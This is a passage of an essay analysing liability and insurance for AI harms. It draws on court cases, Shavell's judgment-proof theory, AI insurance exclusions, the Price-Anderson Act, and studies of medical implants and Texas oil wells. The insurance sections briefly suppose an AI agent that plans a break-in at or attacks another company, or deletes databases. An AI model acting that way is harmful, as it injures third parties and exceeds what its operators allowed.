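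Vasquez was at fault, since watching the road was her job. But people are bad at watching a machine that almost always works, and Uber could have planned for that. The same problem arises when a business asks an employee to approve an AI agent's actions. A clerk who has to approve 400 actions in an eight-hour day has at most 72 seconds for each one. If the clerk approves a disastrous one, the business can blame the clerk instead of the agent or the workload.

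In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided the blame differently. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. When he dropped his phone and reached for it, his foot was on the accelerator. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible, because pressing the accelerator had overridden Autopilot's speed control.

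In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. The claimants had argued that Tesla encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much and let them use it on roads it was not designed for. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Florida does not generally apply joint and several liability in such cases, so Tesla would not have to cover McGee's $86 million share if he could not pay it. McGee had already settled with the claimants privately.

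The claimants also needed evidence that only Tesla was likely to have. The company said it could not find important data from the crash, but an expert working for the claimants recovered it from the car's computer. Few people injured by a chatbot could do the same, because the records are on the developer's servers.

Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. Within weeks of the verdict, Tesla had settled at least two other suits over fatal Autopilot crashes. A large award can therefore help claimants in other cases before the winners receive any money. But the verdict does not bind other juries, which might still put all the blame on the driver.

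### Losses missing from the table

The table leaves out many small losses. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 passengers the same wrong answer that Moffatt received, and each loses C$650.88. If only ten claim and win, the airline pays about C$6,500 in damages and the other 990 passengers lose about C$644,000 in total. Most people won't spend weeks pursuing a few hundred dollars, and some won't know they can make a claim.

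Confidential settlements hide the larger payments. Nobody outside the *Garcia* settlement knows whether the companies paid a token amount or many millions, so the public record may understate what developers have spent. Many consumer contracts also send disputes to private arbitration, where the results may never become public. But the alleged cases may overstate the harm AI has caused, since some of the deaths and crimes might have happened without a chatbot.

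Losses that nobody has traced to an AI system are the hardest to count. A job applicant may never learn that a program rejected her because of a flaw in its training. A patient who follows bad advice from a chatbot may blame the illness for the harm. In the suicide and shooting cases, lawyers could start with the chat logs, but a family that cannot unlock a relative's phone may never learn that such logs exist.

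## Whether making developers pay would produce stronger safeguards

A developer that pays for only part of the harm its models cause has too little reason to prevent the rest. It pays less when a victim never learns that a model was involved, signs a contract that caps the claim, or wins a case against a company that has run out of money. Liability can strengthen safeguards only if developers expect to pay enough in damages to change how much they spend on safeguards.

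In a hypothetical example, a model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss to other people, so the expected loss is $100 million a year. A safeguard costing $40 million a year would halve that chance, preventing $50 million of expected loss a year. The safeguard is therefore worth buying, and a developer that always paid for the whole loss would buy it.

If the developer has only $2 billion, a disaster would bankrupt it, and the victims would bear the other $8 billion. The safeguard would cut the developer's own expected payments from $20 million a year to $10 million. The developer would have to spend $40 million to save $10 million, so it would skip the safeguard.

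A much richer developer might also skip the safeguard if it expects courts to hold it liable only 60 per cent of the time because some victims can't prove their cases. The safeguard would then save it $30 million a year, less than the safeguard costs. Courts could correct this by multiplying damages by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The developer would pay $16.7 billion in the cases it lost and nothing in the others, an average of $10 billion per disaster. The safeguard would again save it $50 million a year.

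The multiplier does nothing to a developer with $2 billion, which could not pay even the original $10 billion. A court could order it to pay $100 billion and it would still lose only $2 billion. In general, a developer's yearly saving from a safeguard is

*S* = *d* × *q* × min(*m* × *L*, *A*)

where *d* is the cut in the yearly chance of disaster, *q* the chance of being held liable, *m* the multiplier, *L* the loss and *A* the most the developer can pay.

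| Developer | Saving without a multiplier | Saving with damages multiplied by 1/0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full, held liable 60% of the time | $30 million, skips the safeguard | $50 million, buys it |
| Can pay only $2 billion, always held liable | $10 million, skips it | $10 million, skips it |

Larger awards work only if the developer can pay them. Even a developer with $12 billion, held liable 60 per cent of the time, would save only $36 million by adding the safeguard, so it would skip it. Courts would also have to know how often developers are held liable. If the true rate were 30 per cent instead of 60, the damages multiplier would have to be 3.3. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, note that economists have often treated defendants who escape liability and defendants who cannot pay as the same problem, and propose separating them. The distinction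 matters here because higher damages can make up for developers sometimes escaping liability, but not for their inability to pay.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call someone who cannot pay a court award "judgment-proof". The standard economic analysis is Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A person with only $30,000 treats an accident that costs others $100,000 the same as one that costs others $30,000. Such people therefore take too little care and take up dangerous activities too readily, as when an electricity company with $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage. A developer in the same position might release a model it would have kept back if it had to pay for the consequences.

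The largest AI developers can cover many claims, but a major incident could exhaust even their funds, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprinted *Wall Street Journal* report. Much of a developer's value comes from expected future sales, which a disaster could destroy just when the developer needed money to pay victims.

Shavell found that negligence law handles this problem better than strict liability does, which counts against favouring strict liability on the grounds that AI disasters could be so large. Suppose the developer in the example has $5 billion. Under strict liability it must pay for harm whether or not it buys the safeguard. The safeguard reduces its expected payment by only $25 million, which is less than the safeguard costs, so it doesn't buy. Under negligence law, a developer that buys the safeguard isn't liable, so buying saves this developer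 its whole expected payment of $50 million, and it buys. A developer needs at least $8 billion for strict liability to give it enough reason to buy the safeguard, but only $4 billion under negligence law.

This advantage depends on a court knowing that reasonable care required the safeguard. It also assumes that a careless developer pays after every disaster, but the developer might avoid liability if claimants can't prove causation. They normally have to show that the safeguard would more likely than not have prevented the disaster, and a safeguard that halves the risk has only an even chance of preventing any particular one.

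### Insurance as a remedy

The usual remedy is to require insurance, as most American states do for drivers. If the developer with $2 billion had to insure against the whole $10 billion loss, a fair premium would be $100 million a year without the safeguard and $50 million with it. The developer would spend $40 million on the safeguard to save $50 million in premiums, and the insurance would compensate victims of a disaster.

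Few judgment-proof companies would buy this much cover voluntarily. If Shavell's person with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000 loss, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses he would never have borne. Even if a law forces him to buy cover, the insurer may be bad at judging risk. If the insurer cannot tell whether a safeguard works, it will charge the same premium either way, and the developer will have no financial reason to pay for one that does. The developer may even take less care, because its own $2 billion is no longer at stake.

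Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that in this situation it may be better to require companies to hold a minimum amount of money. However, both this requirement and compulsory insurance can shut out a small company whose work would do more good than harm, because it cannot raise the required sum or afford the premium.

AI insurers are between these extremes. They cannot estimate a model's yearly chance of causing a disaster, but they can check for simple precautions, such as separate backups and limits on what an agent can spend, and offer lower premiums to businesses that take them.

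Before they cover a model, insurers often run simulations to estimate how frequently it makes mistakes. The *Journal* report describes this as a de facto audit. An insurer has a better incentive to be careful than an auditor the developer chooses and pays, because the insurer loses money if it passes a bad model. But a simulation that measures how often a model misreads invoices is much less useful for predicting whether the model will attack another company.

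Insurers also ask for documents such as evaluation results, records of bias testing and model cards, which summarize what a model can do and how it performed in tests. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, advises companies to limit the consequences of mistakes in their answers to insurers, because an insurer may later use a wrong answer to refuse a claim. If a risk manager states that a person reviews every payment, but one team has quietly stopped these reviews, the company could lose its cover. That risk gives the company a good reason to find out what its teams are doing, but a loss of cover could also leave victims unpaid.

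### What insurers now exclude

Most business insurance policies were written before generative AI and do not mention it. Insurers call this cover "silent" because it neither explicitly includes AI losses nor excludes them. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risks are covered this way, so insurers may owe money for risks they never priced.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The National Law Review describes what each one removes from coverage.

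| Form | Cover it applies to | What it excludes when generative AI is involved |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes put her in hospital. The shop might still be covered if its policy includes CG 40 48, but probably not if it includes CG 40 47. If the chatbot instead falsely called a rival shop a fraud, the chatbot's owner could have to pay under either form, because personal and advertising injury includes libel.

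The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that the National Law Review warns is often broader than business owners expect. An insurer may not have to show that AI was the only or even the main cause. Berkley, another insurer, has introduced an "absolute" exclusion for some specialist policies that could apply to almost any use of AI. Since AI is now built into ordinary office software, a business might trigger such an exclusion without having decided to use AI.

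Insurers have a reasonable case for excluding AI risks, because without exclusions some would have to cover risks they cannot price or refuse to insure businesses that use AI. Others will sell AI cover separately at a higher premium, as happened with cyber insurance. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes the exclusions and has told insurers that it will advise clients to use other insurers. Marsh has a commercial interest in its clients finding cover, but it is probably right that the exclusions will cause more disputes.

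An uninsured business has more reason to be careful, provided it has something to lose. A small shop may be effectively judgment-proof, because it could close instead of paying a large award to a customer. Insurance exclusions could still improve safeguards indirectly if enough businesses refused to buy a model unless its developer shared the risk.

### When one model fails everywhere

Insurance normally works because accidents happen separately. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of making a $1 million claim. It expects about ten claims a year and will rarely get more than 20. It can charge each business a little over $10,000 a year and be fairly sure of covering the claims.

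If all 1,000 businesses use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the average yearly loss is still $10 million, but the insurer receives no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion of claims in the other. If it collected $10 million a year, it would need 100 years of premiums to pay those claims. Hurricane insurers can spread their risk by covering houses in several regions, but a faulty model update can reach every region on the same day.

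This helps explain why AI policies are small. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, or 0.5 per cent of the loss in the $10 billion example. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the *Journal* that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". His business benefits when companies worry about the shortage, but Munich Re's limit supports his claim.

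Insurers also have to decide how many events have occurred. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by a British law firm, points out that thousands of actions by an agent could count as one event or as many. Suppose a business's agent makes 1,000 wrong payments of $20,000 each, and the business's policy covers up to $5 million per event after the business pays the first $100,000. If the payments count as one event, the insurer pays $5 million of the $20 million loss. If they count as 1,000 events, the insurer pays nothing, because each loss is below $100,000.

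A developer whose agent attacks another company may find that its insurance doesn't cover the harm, because many policies exclude harm that the policyholder caused deliberately. An insurer could argue that an agent that planned a break-in acted deliberately, even if nobody at the developer wanted the break-in. Stewarts thinks the developer should reply that intent is a human state of mind. The victim is probably better off, because a typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access whether a person or a program is responsible.

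### A government backstop and the Price-Anderson Act

Some people in the industry want the US government to act as a backstop and pay for losses too large for private insurers. This would protect victims, but a backstop that was free to developers would give them little extra reason to strengthen safeguards. If the government covered the $8 billion that the developer with $2 billion could not pay, the safeguard would still save the developer only $10 million.

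The government could fix this by charging for the cover. A fair fee for the extra $8 billion would be $80 million a year without the safeguard and $40 million with it. The safeguard would then save the developer $50 million a year, counting the $10 million it already saved, which is enough to justify it. But officials, like a private insurer, would have to judge whether the safeguard worked.

The best-known American precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear accidents. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant, and companies were reluctant to build without more protection, so the government promised up to another $500 million. Congress later replaced most of that promise with an industry-funded pool. Each site now carries about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of every American reactor must contribute up to about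 $160 million per reactor. That makes roughly $16 billion available. The companies owe nothing above that limit, and Congress would have to decide who pays the rest.

A pool in which companies help pay for each other's accidents gives each one a reason to care about the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. AI developers could copy this arrangement, and six of them could cover a $10 billion loss by promising about $1.7 billion each. But a pool lets a careless company pass most of the cost of its accidents to careful ones, so it works badly unless members can inspect each other. AI developers might refuse inspections because they guard their training methods closely.

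Critics call the limit on nuclear operators' liability a subsidy because operators pay no premiums for damage above it. Such damage is possible, as the Fukushima disaster has cost Japan well over $100 billion. Estimates of the subsidy range from about $600,000 a year per reactor, by the Congressional Budget Office in 2008, to more than $20 million in some academic work. If the higher figures are right, the limit has made nuclear power look considerably cheaper than it is.

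*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) accepts that the limit on nuclear liability does not reduce the danger, but sees it as a useful bargaining tool. A government could offer AI developers a similar limit in return for meeting strict safety standards and obtaining certification. This is a better bargain than SB 3444, which mainly required documents and testing from developers. But the US government licenses and inspects every nuclear plant, using engineering standards built up over decades. Until AI has comparable standards, a limit on liability would subsidize developers without much assurance of safety.

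### How liability affected medical implants

Developers often warn that liability would slow innovation. The clearest evidence comes from a case that began with a jaw implant made by Vitek, a small company. Surgeons liked the implant at first, but it began to break up inside patients' jaws. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, a much richer company that had supplied one of the implant's plastics.

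Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost the company more than $40 million. It stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants, and several other large suppliers did the same. Heart valve and pacemaker companies that had nothing to do with jaw implants lost their suppliers.

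*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) measures the effect using 46,645 medical device patents from 1985 to 1995. It compares patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after Vitek's bankruptcy, leaving out jaw and breast implants because those had safety problems of their own. The two groups followed similar trends before 1990, but afterwards implant patents fell by 36 per cent relative to the others. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. This suggests that the shortage of materials, and not just patients' fear of implants, caused much of the decline.

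In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making an implant. Implant patents began to recover four to five years later, though Galasso and Luo treat this as an illustration, not a precise measure of the law's effect. They estimate the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year. They do not subtract the value of any injuries patients avoided because fewer new implants reached them.

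Galasso and Luo think AI is prone to the same problem, since large companies supply many small ones that could easily go bankrupt. The comparison fits a company that supplies a general-purpose component and has no influence over the finished product better than it fits a developer that designs a model's safeguards, monitors its use and earns a large income from business customers. DuPont's plastic was not defective, and DuPont could have done little to make Vitek's implant safer. The study therefore supports dividing liability according to how much control each company has, as some of the proposals do, more than protecting developers in general.

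Galasso and Luo's later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), gives a less alarming picture. They followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a major group of lawsuits, its chance of applying to launch a new product of the same type fell by about 40 per cent. Such litigation lasted about seven years on average, so patients could wait a long time for a better device. But launches recovered within about two years after the litigation ended, and the litigation did not harm the company's other product lines.

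The companies also seem to have made safer products. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems reported with devices launched during and after litigation, and companies put more of their research into safety while the lawsuits lasted. Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients used each device, so they could not calculate injury rates. Still, the patents and the injury reports both suggest that lawsuits shifted research towards safety without reducing the total amount of research.

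### Insuring oil wells in Texas

The best evidence that insurance rules can improve safety comes from oil and gas. Companies should plug wells they have finished with, because unplugged wells may leak into groundwater. Small companies in Texas could avoid the cost of plugging by going bankrupt. From 2002, Texas required all producers to have a bond, usually an insurer's promise to the state to pay for clean-up if the producer disappeared. Insurers charged more to producers with bad safety records or weak finances.

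Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, compared producers before and after the change. Texas applied the rule to each company when its yearly licence came up for renewal, and companies could not choose the month, which makes it easier to separate the rule's effect from changes in the oil price. Boomhower reports these results:

| Outcome | Change after the rule |
|---|---|
| Abandoned wells per lease, among companies leaving the industry | Down 65% |
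| Violations of water protection rules | Down about 24% |
| Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled | Down 69%, or 51% when compared with neighbouring Louisiana |

Part of the improvement came from dangerous companies leaving. Among established producers, about 28 per cent of the smallest fifth left in the rule's first year, up from 17 per cent the year before. The figure for the largest fifth stayed at 7 per cent. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, notes that the small drillers with the worst environmental records left and that production moved to larger companies with better ones.

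This is almost exactly what the judgment-proof theory predicts. But an inspector can see whether a company has plugged a well, and insurers had years of accident records. AI insurers have neither advantage yet. The Texas results are therefore a good reason to expect compulsory insurance to work for failures that insurers can check and count, such as agents that delete databases, but a weaker one for unprecedented disasters.

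Companies can also find ways to avoid liability. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a study of four states, including Texas, which found that idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged five years later than those that had not. Small buyers were especially unlikely to plug them. Some sales probably made sense because small companies can run old wells cheaply, but others may have let large companies pass clean-up costs to buyers who would never pay. An AI developer could similarly license a risky model to a company with little money. To prevent this, the developer could remain liable unless the licensee had enough insurance.

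### Secrecy, large companies and open-weight models

A developer that expects lawsuits may disclose less about its failures. Galasso and Luo found some evidence for this in an unusual American reporting system. From 1999 to 2019, the Food and Drug Administration let makers of about 100 kinds of medical device send many problem reports to an unpublished database. Companies with more published reports were more likely to face lawsuits, but unpublished reports had no such effect. Lawyers evidently search public reports for cases. Companies may also delay a safer design during a lawsuit, because the other side could present the change as proof that the old design was defective.

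David Sacks of the White House has suggested a rule for AI that could make this worse. Under it, an insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover a company's directors because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally under the White House Accord. This would give directors a strong reason to fix reported problems, but also a reason to hope that staff don't report any.

Lawmakers can reduce the conflict without abandoning liability. American law generally keeps the reports that hospitals must file about faulty devices out of civil lawsuits. A similar rule could cover AI developers' reports while leaving victims free to prove the same facts with other evidence. Courts could also apply the damages multiplier only to companies that hid a failure. A company that reports its failures promptly is much more likely to have to pay for them, so there is less reason to multiply its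 damages. If hiding a failure gives a company a 40 per cent chance of escaping liability, a multiplier above 1.67 makes reporting cheaper on average.

Large companies can cope with liability more easily than small ones because they can employ more lawyers, negotiate better insurance and survive a bad year. In Texas, an insurance rule drove out many small businesses. If that happened in AI, more customers would depend on the same few models, so a single failure would do more damage.

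But weak liability gives an advantage to companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause. In the $10 billion example, the developer with $2 billion saves $40 million a year by skipping the safeguard, and could use the money to undercut a careful rival. A $10 billion loss does the same harm whether a start-up or a large company causes it. Basing the required insurance on the harm a product could plausibly do would be a better way to protect small companies than weak liability. A three-person firm that sells a recipe chatbot would then need very little insurance.

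Open-weight models are harder to fit into this scheme, because liability can affect only how a developer prepares a model and whether it publishes the model. The developer might not publish a model even when doing so would benefit society. Suppose a free model would be worth $100 million a year to hospitals and researchers, cause $50 million of expected harm, and earn its developer $30 million. Society would gain from its release, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would keep it private. This is a good argument for limiting the developer's liability to dangers it could have found by testing before release.

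Liability will also not work against a developer with no money, or one in a country where victims cannot collect. Extending liability to richer parties who can control the risk, as Shavell suggests, would help in some of these cases. A hospital or cloud company that runs a downloaded model usually has money, and can add its own filters or choose a safer model. An anonymous criminal who runs a downloaded model at home would still escape liability. New York and New Jersey have funds for people injured by uninsured drivers, and AI developers could pay into a similar one. The fund would compensate victims, but it would strengthen safeguards only if developers whose models were harder to misuse paid less.
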